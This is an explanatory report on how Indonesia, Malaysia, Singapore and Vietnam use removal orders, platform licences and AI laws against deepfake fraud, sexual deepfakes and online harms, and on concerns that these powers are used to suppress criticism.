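# How Southeast Asian governments regulate generative AI and synthetic media

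## The countries, their regulators and the harms they are responding to

Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam all have rules for generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Most of these rules respond to harmful uses of the output, such as fraud that imitates a real person's face or voice, fake nude pictures of classmates, and fake speeches by politicians. The four governments have mostly relied on older powers over online content, and only Vietnam has passed a general law on AI systems. Much of the rest is guidance with no penalties.

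### What a deepfake is, and where the law can act

The Singapore law firm Drew & Napier, in *How the Use of Artificial Intelligence Is Regulated in Southeast Asia* (2026), explains that a generative model learns the patterns in its training data and then produces new material with similar characteristics. A model trained on photographs of faces can therefore create a face that belongs to nobody, or put a real woman's face on a body that is not hers. Synthetic media are images, audio or video that AI has made or altered, and a deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. INTERPOL, the international police organisation, dates the first deepfake to 2017, when making one took some skill. It now describes offenders who make them with ordinary equipment and no technical training.

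Non-consensual intimate imagery is a wider category, covering any sexual or nude picture of a person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent, including real photographs that a former partner posts.

In April 2025 a teenage boy in Malaysia was accused of making explicit deepfakes of girls at his school and selling them on social media. To prevent similar cases, a government can put pressure on the companies that make the tools, the services where the images circulate, or the people who make and sell the images.

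Pressure on the provider, the company that develops an AI system or puts it on the market under its own name, has the widest effect because the provider can build the product to refuse harmful requests from any user. But the provider is usually in another country, and some providers release models for anyone to download, after which they have little control over how people run them. Between the provider and the public there is often a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or service. For example, a small firm that builds a "nudifying" app on another company's image model is a deployer, and it may be harder to find than the model's provider.

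Platforms such as X, Facebook and TikTok are easier for a regulator to press because they have local users and advertisers, and sometimes a local office. Regulators usually use a removal order, which legally requires a platform to take down or stop showing specific content. An order works only after a picture has been released, and people who saved a copy can post it again. Removal orders also work poorly in private chats. Inshik Sim, who coordinated the latest regional crime report of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), told reporters that AI-generated sexual images of children are circulating on encrypted services, according to Fortune's *U.N. reports Southeast Asia's criminal networks are using tech* (2026).

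Criminal law deals with the person who makes or posts the material. It is practical to enforce against a pupil at the victim's school, but much less so against someone working under a false name from a guarded compound in Myanmar. If a foreign company will not cooperate, a state can use a blunter measure, an access block, which orders internet providers to stop users in the country from reaching the whole service. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, in January 2026.

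### Four states and one association

Indonesia is by far the largest of the four, with about 285 million people and more than 200 million internet users. It is a presidential republic with direct elections. The Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs, known as Komdigi, regulates online content and has taken the lead on AI ethics. It was called the Ministry of Communication and Informatics until late 2024, and its older documents carry that name.

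Vietnam has about 101 million people, roughly 80 million of them online. The Ministry of Science and Technology is in charge of AI, while the Ministry of Public Security, which also runs the police, handles cybersecurity. The Communist Party is the only legal party, so voters cannot replace the government that decides what counts as harmful content and has the power to remove it.

Malaysia is a federal constitutional monarchy with an elected parliament and about 34 million people, nearly all of whom use the internet. The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) regulates online content and telecoms. The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation wrote the national AI guidelines, and the Ministry of Digital has been preparing an AI bill.

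Singapore is a parliamentary republic of about 6 million people, almost all of whom have internet access. The People's Action Party has governed it since 1959. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) writes the country's AI frameworks and regulates broadcasting and online safety. The police and the Ministry of Home Affairs deal with scams and other online crime.

None of the four countries is home to a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Those companies are American and Chinese. Singapore comes closest to a national effort with SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, but several versions build on models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. All four governments are therefore regulating products whose design they do not control.

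Southeast Asian governments could pool their influence through the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which was founded in 1967 and has had eleven members since Timor-Leste joined in October 2025. Its charter provides for decisions by consultation and consensus, so a single determined member can hold up a proposal. Unlike the European Union, ASEAN has no body that can pass laws binding on its members. Its guides on AI are therefore voluntary.

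### What the scam figures count

The largest numbers in the regional debate come from UNODC. A threat assessment it released in Bangkok in July 2026 estimated that online scams caused losses of between US$88.3 billion and US$114.1 billion in 2025 across East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand (The Eastleigh Voice, *UN warns South-East Asia's organised crime networks now global, tech‑driven*). For 2023, UNODC had estimated losses of US$18 billion to US$37 billion, a range it repeated in May 2026 in its *Research Brief on Transnational Organized Crime*.

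Newspapers have compared the two estimates, but the earlier one covers only victims in East and Southeast Asia, while the newer one covers a wider area. That probably explains little of the difference, because Australia and New Zealand together have only about 33 million people, and the top of the old range is US$51 billion below the bottom of the new one. Neither estimate is a tally of police reports. UNODC acknowledges in its brief that much of the harm from organised crime is hidden and cannot be measured directly, so the width of the ranges should be taken seriously.

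Most of the 2025 losses came from investment fraud, and China, South Korea and Taiwan reported the largest losses, according to The Standard's *Scam losses in Asian regions up to US$114 bn in 2025*. None of these is among the four states. The UNODC estimate excludes victims outside the area, although scammers in Southeast Asia target them too. According to UN News (2026), the United States reported losing US$10 billion to operations based in the region in 2024. *Crime Justice Trends Quarterly* (2026), from the UN's crime research institute, UNICRI, cites a UN human rights office estimate of what scammers take in: about US$64 billion a year worldwide, more than US$43.8 billion of it in the Mekong region, which includes Vietnam. This figure cannot be added to the UNODC estimate or subtracted from it.

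More important for AI regulation, both UNODC ranges cover online scams of every kind, not just those that use deepfakes. UNODC describes generative AI as one of several tools that scammers use, along with cryptocurrency and encrypted messaging. The uses it describes include phishing messages, live deepfake video and voice calls, and translation that lets one gang work in many languages. In *Malaysia Must Lead ASEAN In Combating Deepfake Threats With Stronger Legal Protections*, a commentary for Malaysia's national news agency, Nordin and Che Kasim (2025) attributed the whole US$18–37 billion to scams that use deepfakes and used the figure to argue for a new law. There may be a good case for such a law, but that figure does not support it.

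Individual cases show more clearly how deepfakes contribute to fraud. In 2025, police in Singapore and Hong Kong helped recover more than US$499,000 that an employee of a multinational company had paid out after criminals used deepfakes to pose as the chief executive and a lawyer. In Indonesia, scammers used a deepfake of President Prabowo Subianto to lure people into a payment scam that reached 20 provinces. Vietnamese authorities broke up a ring that had laundered an estimated US$39 million in seven months by using AI-generated identities to get past bank checks. INTERPOL, which reported these cases, believes deepfakes make scams more likely to succeed. That is plausible, but the cases do not show by how much.

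### What the police see

INTERPOL studied synthetic media in Southeast Asia as part of a project funded by the Japanese government. Nine countries took part, including all four discussed here. In 2025, INTERPOL staff interviewed officers, visited some of the countries and sent out questionnaires, then added material from companies, academics and published sources. The study records what worries police and does not measure crime. Officers most often mentioned the impersonation of public figures, followed by the impersonation of private citizens. Identity fraud and deepfake pornography came next, ahead of fake news, election falsehoods and online harassment.

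Laos had registered no synthetic media cases in the past year and Cambodia three. The Philippines reported seven, out of 10,004 registered cybercrimes. INTERPOL attributes these low counts mainly to record-keeping, since police forces have no separate category for AI offences and file them under identity theft, child abuse or defamation. Victims may also not realise that a voice or face was fake, and the officer at the front desk may not know what to ask. All this is probably true, but the counts would also be low if deepfakes still played a part in only a small share of online crime, and it is impossible to tell from current police records which explanation matters more. Cybercrime overall is common, making up around 30% of all recorded crime in more than half the countries that INTERPOL surveyed for a separate assessment of Asia and the South Pacific, according to The Next Web's *Interpol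 reports a sharp rise in cybercrime and scams across Asia*.

Companies that sell protection against deepfakes have filled the gap with their own statistics. The best known come from Sumsub, an identity verification firm. Nordin and Che Kasim quote its figures, which show deepfake incidents rising between 2022 and 2023 by 1,000% in Malaysia, 1,530% across Asia-Pacific and 4,500% in the Philippines. These percentages mean little without the starting numbers, since a rise from 10 incidents to 163 and a rise from 10,000 to 163,000 are both increases of 1,530%. Such a firm also sees mainly the attempts that its customers' systems catch, so its count can grow because it has won more customers or improved its detector. It has an obvious commercial interest in making people worry about deepfakes.

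Such figures gain authority as others repeat them. Silicon Republic's *Southeast Asian criminal groups run amok on Telegram, UN says* (2024) opens its account of a UNODC report with the same 1,530%, but describes it as a rise in "deepfake-related crimes" and doesn't mention a vendor. INTERPOL cites a Sumsub survey on fear of election deepfakes and thanks a Sumsub manager for peer-reviewing its study. The trend may still be real, but several apparently independent warnings may go back to one company's customer data, so legislators would do better to rely on the police cases.

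### Sexual deepfakes

The evidence on sexual deepfakes consists almost entirely of such cases. In November 2024, more than 100 public servants in over 30 Singapore government agencies received doctored pictures of themselves with threats demanding US$50,000 each. This type of blackmail, known as sextortion, used to require a real compromising image, but offenders can now use a fake and reuse it by swapping in the next victim's face. Other offenders do not demand money. In Indonesia, a university student was accused of taking female students' photographs from social media and turning them into explicit deepfakes, with at least 37 people affected. Pupils in Singapore faced similar accusations in 2024, a few months before the Malaysian case.

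Counts exist mainly for sexual abuse images of children, and the clearest one is not specific to Southeast Asia. In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and works to have it removed, assessed just over 8,000 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse from across the web. Of the videos, 65% fell into the most severe legal category. UNODC's Sim described a "huge jump" in such images in Southeast Asia, but no number appears in the press accounts.

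This small sample suggests a practical difference from fraud. In the school and university cases, the victims knew the accused, who lived under the same law and within reach of the local police. Scam gangs mostly work across borders, and UNODC reports that raids have pushed them out of large compounds into villas and other countries. Prosecution is therefore a realistic response to much sexual abuse with deepfakes, but governments have to rely more on platforms, banks and providers to counter fraud.

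### The main instruments

Vietnam's AI Law is the first standalone one in Southeast Asia, according to *From Framework to Implementation*, the Tech for Good Institute's tracker of the region's technology rules. In its July 2026 guide, Drew & Napier found no equivalent in the other three states. Malaysia's bill was then out for public consultation, and its entry in the table is the most likely to have changed by December.

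| State | Binding law on AI systems | Main removal power | Main voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | None as of mid-2026; legislation expected | Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020 on private electronic system operators (in force) | Circular Letter 9 of 2023 on AI ethics (issued) |
| Malaysia | None as of mid-2026; AI Governance Bill in draft | Online Safety Act 2025 (in force) | National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics, 2024 (published) |
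| Singapore | None as of mid-2026 | Online Criminal Harms Act 2023 (in force) | Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI, 2024 (published) |
| Vietnam | Law on Artificial Intelligence, No. 134 of 2025 (in force since early 2026) | Decree 147 of 2024 on internet services and online information (in force from December 2024) | National AI ethics framework, Circular 5 of 2026 (issued) |

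## Orders to remove content

The governments of Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Vietnam can get a post taken down or hidden from local users without asking a court first. Most of the laws they use apply equally to posts made by people and by AI models. The laws differ in what triggers an order, who can issue it, how long a platform has to comply, what it risks by refusing, and who can overturn the order.

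### Singapore

Singapore spreads its powers over three laws. The best known, the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019 (POFMA), has been in force since October 2019. Any minister can use it when someone has communicated a false statement of fact in Singapore and the minister thinks an order would be in the public interest. The Act defines these terms broadly. In LawPlayer's copy of the statute, *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019* (2019), a statement can be a moving image or a sound, and it counts as false if even part of it is misleading. The public interest includes protecting public finances and preventing a loss of public confidence in the Government. The minister instructs the POFMA Office, which sends out the order with a deadline.

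POFMA orders do not always require removal. A correction direction requires the person who posted a statement to attach a notice that it is false, but the post stays up. The direction can apply even if the person had no reason to doubt the statement. A targeted correction direction requires the platform to show the notice to users in Singapore who open the post. To have the material taken down, the minister must issue a stop communication direction to the poster or a disabling direction to the platform.

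An individual who ignores any of these orders risks a fine of up to S$20,000, twelve months in prison, or both. A platform that ignores a direction risks a fine of up to S$1 million, and up to S$100,000 more for each day the offence continues after conviction. The minister can also have IMDA order internet providers to block the page.

Anyone who wants to challenge a direction must first ask the minister who issued it to change or cancel it, and can go to the High Court only if the minister refuses. The court can set a direction aside if the statement was true or was not a statement of fact, if the recipient did not communicate it, or if compliance is technically impossible. It cannot set one aside on the ground that the minister misjudged the public interest. The recipient must comply in the meantime, according to the POFMA Office's FAQ.

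The second law, the Online Criminal Harms Act 2023, deals with crime and does not involve ministers in individual cases. Designated officers, whom the government appoints from ministries and public bodies, can issue a direction when they reasonably suspect that online activity furthers an offence listed in the Act. The threshold is lower for scams and malicious cyber activity. According to *Commencement of the Online Criminal Harms Act (OCHA) on 1 February 2024* (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2024), officers need only suspect that someone is preparing a scam, so they can act before anyone has lost money.

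Under Singapore's *Online Criminal Harms Act 2023* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2023), officers can direct a poster to take material down, a platform to hide it or restrict an account, an internet provider to block a site, and an app store to withdraw an app. They do not have to hear from those affected first. Each direction has its own deadline. Ignoring a direction is an offence, after which the authorities can restrict access to the service itself. The recipient has 30 days to ask a designated officer to reconsider, and can then appeal to a Reviewing Tribunal made up of a district judge or magistrate. The person who posted the material can also challenge a direction to hide it. Directions stay in force while they are being reconsidered or appealed.

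The third law, the Broadcasting Act, lets IMDA direct social media services to block "egregious" content (IMDA, *Online Safety Assessment Report 2025*). IMDA gave its first notice to a platform under the amended Act over a Facebook page and group that contained child sexual abuse material, and Meta removed both within 24 hours (IMDA, 2023). The power is designed for material like this, so it is poorly suited to financial fraud. People who appear in sexual deepfakes also have a newer option, the Online Safety Commission.

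### Malaysia

Section 233 of Malaysia's Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 makes it a crime to send obscene, indecent, false, menacing or grossly offensive messages in order to annoy, abuse, threaten or harass another person. Amendments that took effect in February 2025 raised the maximum fine from RM50,000 to RM500,000 and the maximum prison term from one year to two.

Those penalties apply to the person who posts, and the section sets no deadline for platforms. In practice, MCMC reports a post to the platform as unlawful and asks the company to remove it or hide it in Malaysia. The company can refuse, although the Online Safety Act 2025 now gives MCMC firmer powers over large platforms. An informal request is quicker for MCMC than a prosecution and harder for the poster to contest. An accused poster gets a trial, but someone whose post is removed after a request has the platform's complaint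 form and, in principle, judicial review, and may struggle to show that there was an official decision to review.

### Indonesia

Indonesia orders platforms to remove content mainly under Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020. The regulation covers content that breaks any Indonesian law and content that disturbs the public or public order, a vague category. Komdigi can act on its own initiative or pass on requests from the police, the courts, other ministries and the public. As issued, the regulation gave platforms 24 hours to comply, or four hours if the ministry classed the request as urgent, as it can for terrorism or child sexual abuse material. *Indonesia*, Meta's running report on content it restricts in the country, still listed the regulation as a legal basis for restrictions in the second half of 2025.

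Komdigi tracks compliance through an electronic system called SAMAN, short for the Indonesian for "content moderation compliance system". A platform that ignores an order receives a series of warning letters, then faces a fine and finally an access block. The system was in the last weeks of a year-long pilot when Databoks published *Kominfo Blocks 2.1 Million Pieces of Content Until September 2025* (2025). Ministerial Decree 522 of 2024 sets out the detailed procedure. The Indonesian media watchdog Remotivi criticised the decree in *Tata Kelola Moderasi Konten yang Akuntabel dan Demokratis di Indonesia* (2025), a paper on accountable and democratic moderation.

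Apart from the administrative courts, no independent body reviews Komdigi's orders before or after they take effect. The ministry has instead called on platforms to justify restrictions clearly and give users a workable way to appeal, according to Antara's *Indonesia urges platforms to disclose AI, algorithm practices* (2026).

### Vietnam

Vietnam's Decree 147 of 2024 gives platforms 24 hours to remove content after an official request. The requests come from the Ministry of Public Security and from the Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism, which took over responsibility for online content from the former Ministry of Information and Communications. Meta's *Vietnam* suggests that the most common reason for a request is information that "distorts, slanders, or insults" an organisation's reputation or a person's honour.

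The cybersecurity law of 2025, in force since July 2026, replaced a 2018 law. Its list of prohibited acts includes the unlawful use of AI to fake another person's image or voice. It is the only one of these general laws with a rule written for deepfakes.

Platforms that refuse removal orders risk fines and losing access to the market. Foreign companies and users can turn only to general complaint procedures and courts that answer to the ruling party, since there is no specialised tribunal. Platforms can bargain, and Meta's disclosures show that it does.

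| Power (all in force) | Trigger | Who acts | Deadline | Main penalty | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, POFMA | False statement of fact, if a minister sees a public interest | Any minister, through the POFMA Office | Set in each order | Platform: up to S$1 million, plus daily fines | Same minister, then High Court on limited grounds |
| Singapore, Online Criminal Harms Act | Suspected crime, with a lower bar for scams | Designated officers | Set in each order | Prosecution; restriction of the service | Designated officer, then Reviewing Tribunal |
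| Malaysia, section 233 | Obscene, false, menacing or grossly offensive messages sent with ill intent | MCMC, by request to the platform | None in the section | Poster: up to RM500,000 and two years in prison | No special route against a request |
| Indonesia, Regulation 5 of 2020 | Content that breaks any law or disturbs the public | Komdigi | 24 hours, or 4 if urgent | Fines, then an access block | No independent body |
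| Vietnam, Decree 147 and cybersecurity law | Unlawful content, including insults to reputation | Two ministries | 24 hours | Fines; restricted access to the service | No independent body |

### A fake finance minister in four countries

Fraudsters abroad might post a deepfake on Facebook of the finance minister recommending an investment, with a link to a site that collects deposits.

In Singapore, a designated officer needs only to suspect that the video is a scam. The officer can then direct Meta to hide the video and identical copies and to restrict the account, and can direct internet providers to block the site. A version with a new caption or crop is not identical, though, and may need a new direction. The finance minister could also use POFMA, since the video is a false statement that touches public finances. A targeted correction direction can require the largest platforms to notify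 users who have already watched the video. For fraud, this may be more useful than removal, because the people most at risk have seen the pitch but not yet paid.

Singapore's government has also pressed Meta to stop such videos before they spread. K Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, told Parliament that Meta was under a directive to strengthen Facebook's defences against impersonation scams (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Whether Meta Complied with Implementation Directive*). Among other things, Meta had to prevent scam advertisements from using photos and videos of senior office holders.

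In Malaysia, MCMC would report the video to Meta, and the police commercial crime unit might do so too. According to Meta's *Malaysia*, that unit's reports led the company to restrict over 270 items in the first half of 2025, most of them linked to scams, fraud and pharmaceutical drugs. Meta would probably comply, since fraud also breaks its own rules. The larger fines in section 233 would have little effect on a gang in another country.

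In Indonesia, the ministry Komdigi could easily identify a law that a deepfake video breaks, and Meta would have a day to act, or four hours if the ministry called the matter urgent. The deepfake of President Prabowo suggests that such a video can spread widely before a platform receives an order. In Vietnam, officials could rely on the deepfake ban, the rules on fraud or the rule on personal honour, and the threat of losing market access would put pressure on Meta to comply.

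All four systems can deal with the fake, and they probably differ less in speed than their laws suggest. They differ more clearly when the minister claims that a genuine, embarrassing recording is a deepfake. In Singapore, the person who posted it could prove in the High Court that it was real, but only after complying with the order and after the minister had refused to withdraw it. In Malaysia, Meta would have to judge the recording for itself. In Indonesia and Vietnam, Meta would have a day to decide and no independent body to ask.

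### How often governments use the powers

The POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026) records 92 cases since the Act came into force, with 146 correction directions, 39 targeted correction directions and 5 general ones, which carry a correction to a wide audience. It records no stop communication directions or disabling directions. Singapore has therefore used its best-known removal law almost entirely to attach corrections. It has also issued five access blocking orders against sites and three orders that made platforms disable access to pages already on an official list of repeat offenders.

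Singapore's takedowns happen under the Online Criminal Harms Act, and more than nine in ten have concerned scams, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Over 9 in 10 pieces of criminal cybercontent taken down were scams*. In one exception, the police sent Meta five disabling directions in March 2026 over a video of a man stepping on the Quran, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore Police Force issued disabling directions to Meta* (2026). Shanmugam told Parliament that officials had issued no directions against extremist content under that Act or the Broadcasting Act, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Data on Direction and Order Issuance for Platform Removal*.

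Indonesia's numbers are much larger. Its communications ministry, Komdigi, told Antara (2025) that it had removed about 2.8 million items between 20 October 2024 and 16 September 2025, of which 2.1 million involved online gambling. Over 1.9 million of the items, about two-thirds of the total, were gambling websites, while 94,004 gambling items were on Meta's apps and 1,742 were on Telegram. Ridwan (2026), in *Distribution of Negative Content on Social Media Blocked by Komdigi in 2025*, reported that social media accounted for 379,405 of 2.74 million blocked items, or about 14%.

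Meta reported restricting over 27 million items in Indonesia in the second half of 2025. The vast majority were gambling posts that Meta had to find and restrict itself to comply with local law. Only about 24,000, or roughly one in a thousand, came from Komdigi's reports, so the total is not a count of government orders. Komdigi still issued Meta a "stern warning" in March 2026 over low compliance with requests on gambling and disinformation, according to *Indonesia issues 'stern warning' to Meta over disinformation and online gambling* (Miller, 2026).

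*Malaysia sees 16-fold increase in restricted online content* (Free Malaysia Today, 2024) reported that Meta restricted about 4,700 items in Malaysia in the second half of 2023. In the first half of 2025, Meta restricted over 13,000 there in response to reports from MCMC. In Vietnam, it restricted over 3,200 items in the first half of 2024 and over 5,300 in the second half of 2025. The rise in both countries could come from more harmful content, more active regulators or greater compliance by Meta, and the totals don't show how much each contributed.

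The published statistics do not show how many orders concern AI-made content. The POFMA Office does not break its cases down that way, and Meta sorts its figures by the law a post allegedly broke. The deepfake of the finance minister might not appear in Meta's count. If it ran as a paid advertisement, Meta would remove it worldwide under its advertising policies, and Meta's report excludes advertisements, according to *How we assess reports of content violating local law*. Scam advertisements are one of the main places to look for deepfakes, so the published statistics probably miss many deepfakes.

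### Removing criticism

Officials can use these orders to remove a critic's content as quickly as a fraudster's, within a day, and three of the four states have no independent body that regularly checks whether an order targets fraud or criticism. The evidence that officials use the powers against critics is strongest in Vietnam, and much of it comes from the companies themselves.

The items Meta blocked in early 2024 included a report on Vietnamese officials accused of sexual assault during a trip to New Zealand, according to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook blocks post on alleged sex assault by Vietnamese officials* (2024). The campaign group Legal Initiatives for Vietnam put tech companies' compliance with content requests consistently above 90%, according to Global Voices' *How tech companies enable censorship in Vietnam* (2024). In August 2026 the Ministry of Public Security asked Meta to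 restrict 100 Facebook pages and profiles of overseas political groups and activists known for criticising the government. Meta found that none of the material broke its own rules. It temporarily restricted 23 of the pages and profiles and did not restrict the other 77, according to its *Case studies*.

The same month, the ministry demanded that Meta adjust the algorithms of Threads, its text-based network, to limit the spread of posts about a 2025 traffic incident. Meta kept certain topics off the trending list in Vietnam but left the posts visible and searchable. Meta said it did this to keep Threads available in the country. This form of control is less visible than a removal order because no posts are taken down, so users have nothing to appeal.

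In *Meta Must Pushback on the Vietnamese Government's Censorship Demands*, Viet Tan, a pro-democracy group that Hanoi treats as a terrorist organisation, counted 20 blocked pages in December 2025. The group has a stake in the matter because one of the pages was its own, but the count came from Meta's disclosures. Global Voices reports that Vietnam's government acknowledges that much of the restricted material is criticism of the government, but argues that such material is unlawful because it distorts or slanders.

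Singapore's government argues more convincingly that a correction leaves the disputed words in place for readers to judge. The record of zero disabling directions supports this argument. But the disputes often concern the government's own conduct. In November 2024 the Ministry of Home Affairs had the POFMA Office order Meta to attach corrections to posts that repeated claims by the Transformative Justice Collective, a group that campaigns against the death penalty. Marketing-Interactive's *Meta handed POFMA order after users reposted false claims* counted 10 Facebook and 30 Instagram posts, which concerned the scheduling of executions and the prosecution of drug traffickers. The ministry responsible for the prisons was therefore the first to judge claims about executions. The Act also allows more than corrections. According to Marketing-Interactive's *Facebook complies with MCI's page restriction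 request, makes concerns known*, Facebook restricted access in Singapore to two pages linked to the government critic Alex Tan in 2020, said it was "legally compelled" to do so, and made its concerns public.

In Malaysia, Meta reported that the more than 3,500 items it restricted between July 2022 and June 2023 included criticism of the government. MCMC replied that its requests protected users from growing online harms and were "not about stifling diverse views" (The Jakarta Post, *Meta, TikTok report jump in Malaysia govt requests to remove content*, 2023). For the first half of 2025, Meta listed gambling, hate speech and fraud "among others". Political requests may have become rarer, or Meta may have included them in "others".

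Indonesia's Komdigi demanded that X take down a post about the mass rapes of 1998 by the history outlet Neohistoria, according to Global Press Journal's *Harmful Content, Hard Truths*. The outlet's founder, Daniel Limantara, said the post was historical fact and nobody had told him what was wrong with it. Nenden Sekar Arum, who heads the Southeast Asia Freedom of Expression Network (SAFEnet), sees the demand as part of a pattern. Limantara's second complaint is the more important one, because without stated reasons neither a court nor the public can tell a mistake from a political decision.

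### Forest fires and Meta AI

Indonesia's handling of a disaster came under the same suspicion in October 2026. Haze from forest and peatland fires covered parts of Sumatra, Kalimantan and Papua, and users complained that platforms had taken down their posts about the fires or "shadow banned" them, showing them to fewer people without notice. *Govt denies censoring wildfire posts on social media* (Hanung, 2026) dates the complaints to the week before 22 October. According to The Jakarta Post's *Censorship by proxy* (2026), activists, civil society groups and even regional officials reported the same thing.

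Some of the alarm came from answers by Meta AI, the chatbot in Meta's apps, which people linked to the alleged restrictions on content about Indonesia's forest and land fires. CNN Indonesia's *Menkomdigi Bantah Pemerintah Minta Platform Hapus Konten Karhutla* (2026) reported that the communications minister, Meutya Hafid, denied that the government had asked platforms to delete criticism of its response to the fires. A day later her ministry said that it had never asked for any fire-related content to be removed or restricted, and that it had asked Meta for an explanation. Mediodecci Lustarini, a senior official in charge of digital oversight, added that a chatbot's answer is neither a company statement nor proof of an allegation, and that criticism of the government is free expression and must not count as a violation.

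She was right about the chatbot. Meta AI generates plausible answers to whatever users ask, and unless Meta connects it to the company's records of government requests, it has no access to information about who asked for what. Its answers therefore cannot show whether the ministry requested any restrictions.

Meta's notices to users would be better evidence. When Meta restricts a post at a government's legal request, it tells most users which state authority made the request, and Meta's *Content Restrictions Based on Local Law* does not list Indonesia among the exceptions. If Komdigi had ordered many of the fire posts hidden under local law, many of the people who posted them should have notices that name it. But notices would not settle the matter, because the report excludes posts that Meta removes under its own rules after an official flags them, and may also exclude posts that the algorithm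 shows to fewer people.

Nafian (2026) reported in *Disebut Batasi Konten Karhutla, Komdigi Siap Buka Data* that by November the monitoring groups Remotivi and SAFEnet had counted 127 moderated items, 13 of them about the fires. Thirteen items are too few to demonstrate a campaign against coverage of the fires, though the groups could count only the cases they found. Komdigi disputed part of the count and offered to compare the list with its own records. Mediodecci said the ministry could not alter those records because it sends its requests through an electronic system shared with the platforms. The comparison would show whether Komdigi had used that system against any of the 127 items, but it would miss requests made by phone or by another part of the government.

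## Licences and standing safety duties for platforms

A standing duty applies to a platform's whole service at all times, whereas a removal order deals with one post after an official has seen it. The company has to look for risks, give users a working way to complain, protect children and show a regulator that it has done so. This suits synthetic media because anyone can make a new fake in minutes and no ministry can order the removal of each one, but it leaves most decisions about individual posts to the company. Malaysia attaches standing duties to a licence, Singapore puts them in a binding code for services it names, and Indonesia has concentrated on protecting children.

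### Malaysia's licence

Since 1 January 2025, Malaysia has required social media and messaging services with at least eight million users in the country to hold a class licence from MCMC. A week after the rule took effect, X told MCMC that it had too few users to need one, and YouTube had not applied, according to Marketing-Interactive's *MY govt to verify X's claims following social media license snub*. SoyaCincau (2026) reported that only TikTok, WeChat and Telegram ever obtained a licence. Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and YouTube did not, although all four were above the threshold.

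In December 2025, MCMC announced that it would treat every service above the threshold as registered from 1 January 2026, whether or not the company had applied (Bernama's *Messaging, Social Media Platforms With 8 Million Users Deemed Licensed From 2026* (2025)).

That did not settle which platforms count as large. On 22 January 2026 the communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, told Parliament that X was exempt because it had reported fewer than eight million Malaysian users, according to Bernama's *Social media licence* (2026). A year earlier he had said that MCMC needed time to verify the claim, so the exemption apparently still rested on X's own count. After Grok was misused on X, Fahmi promised to review the threshold, but in August it was still eight million, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia was confident in its social media ban* (2026).

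### The Online Safety Act 2025

The licence matters mainly because the duties in the Online Safety Act 2025, in force since 1 January 2026, fall on licensed companies, including those with no office in Malaysia, and not on users. The duties do not cover private messaging, which the Government of Malaysia's *Online Safety Act 2025* (2025) defines as sending content to a limited number of recipients whom the user chooses. WhatsApp's main function is therefore outside the Act, even though it is a registered service, and the Act would probably not cover a fake nude that pupils share in a class group chat.

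The Act lists nine kinds of harmful content:

- child sexual abuse material
- financial fraud
- obscene content
- indecent content
- threatening, abusive or insulting content that may cause distress
- content that may incite violence or terrorism
- content that may lead a child to self-harm
- content that may promote ill-will or disturb public tranquillity
- content that promotes dangerous drugs

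The first two are "priority" content, which platforms must handle fastest. The list does not mention deepfakes or non-consensual intimate imagery. A deepfake investment pitch counts as fraud, and a sexual deepfake of a schoolgirl is priority content if it meets the definition in Malaysia's law on sexual offences against children. A sexual deepfake of an adult woman is covered only if it counts as obscenity, indecency or harassment.

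This affects how quickly Instagram, for example, must respond to a complaint. In both cases it has one hour to acknowledge the report and 12 hours to make a first assessment, according to Mayer Brown's *Short Deadlines, Significant Penalties* (2026), a law firm's guide to the Act. If the victim is a child and Instagram does not dismiss the report, it must immediately hide the picture from everyone for 24 hours while it decides, then remove it permanently within an hour of confirming what it is. If she is an adult, the regulations allow four hours to hide the picture and 12 hours after confirmation to remove it permanently. Under section 22 of the Act a company "shall" hide priority content, but under section 23 it "may" hide other harmful content, so a company that leaves the woman's picture up while it decides may not be breaking the law. She might do better to complain to MCMC, which must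 order permanent removal if it finds on reasonable grounds that the picture is harmful.

MCMC can also act against unlicensed services. If the picture is on X, MCMC can instruct internet providers to block the relevant part of their networks. Because traffic to sites like X is encrypted, an internet provider generally cannot block a single post, so in practice MCMC chooses between blocking the whole site and leaving the picture up.

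People whose posts MCMC orders removed have more protection under the Act than they had against MCMC's informal requests. The platform must notify them, and anyone aggrieved by an order can appeal to an Online Safety Appeal Tribunal, chaired by a High Court judge. The communications minister appoints the tribunal's members and can dismiss them for unsatisfactory performance. The Act leaves MCMC's older powers intact, so MCMC can keep sending informal requests, which cannot be appealed to the tribunal.

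MCMC can itself impose a penalty of up to RM10 million on a company that neglects its standing duties. Ignoring one of MCMC's formal orders is a criminal offence, punishable by a fine of up to RM1 million, plus up to RM100,000 for each day the offence continues after conviction. These are small sums for Meta or Google. Prosecutors can also charge directors and compliance officers personally, which may worry the companies more, at least if those people live where Malaysia can prosecute them.

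### Chatbots and image generators

For now, stand-alone chatbots and image generators are outside these duties in practice. Apart from networks, the Act applies to services that let users communicate with each other and services that provide content over the internet. A chatbot could be the second kind of service but not the first. However, only licensed companies have duties, and automatic registration covers only messaging and social media, so an AI company without a licence has no duties under the Act, however many Malaysians use its product.

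AI tools inside a licensed platform can fall under the platform's duties. Meta, for example, would have to consider Meta AI when it assesses the risks of Facebook and Instagram, at least where users publish what the tool produces. A one-to-one chat with the bot might count as private messaging, which is exempt.

Grok fell into both gaps because it was an AI product inside a platform, X, that was below the threshold. Fahmi called the case "hybrid". The Vibes, a Malaysian news site, reported that in January MCMC urged all platforms accessible in Malaysia to add safeguards to chatbots and image-editing tools. However, MCMC could not enforce the Act's standing duties against X. Malaysia's draft AI Governance Bill would require developers of chatbots for children to build in safety features from the start (The Star's *Children's AI chatbots must be safe by design, says ministry* (2026)).

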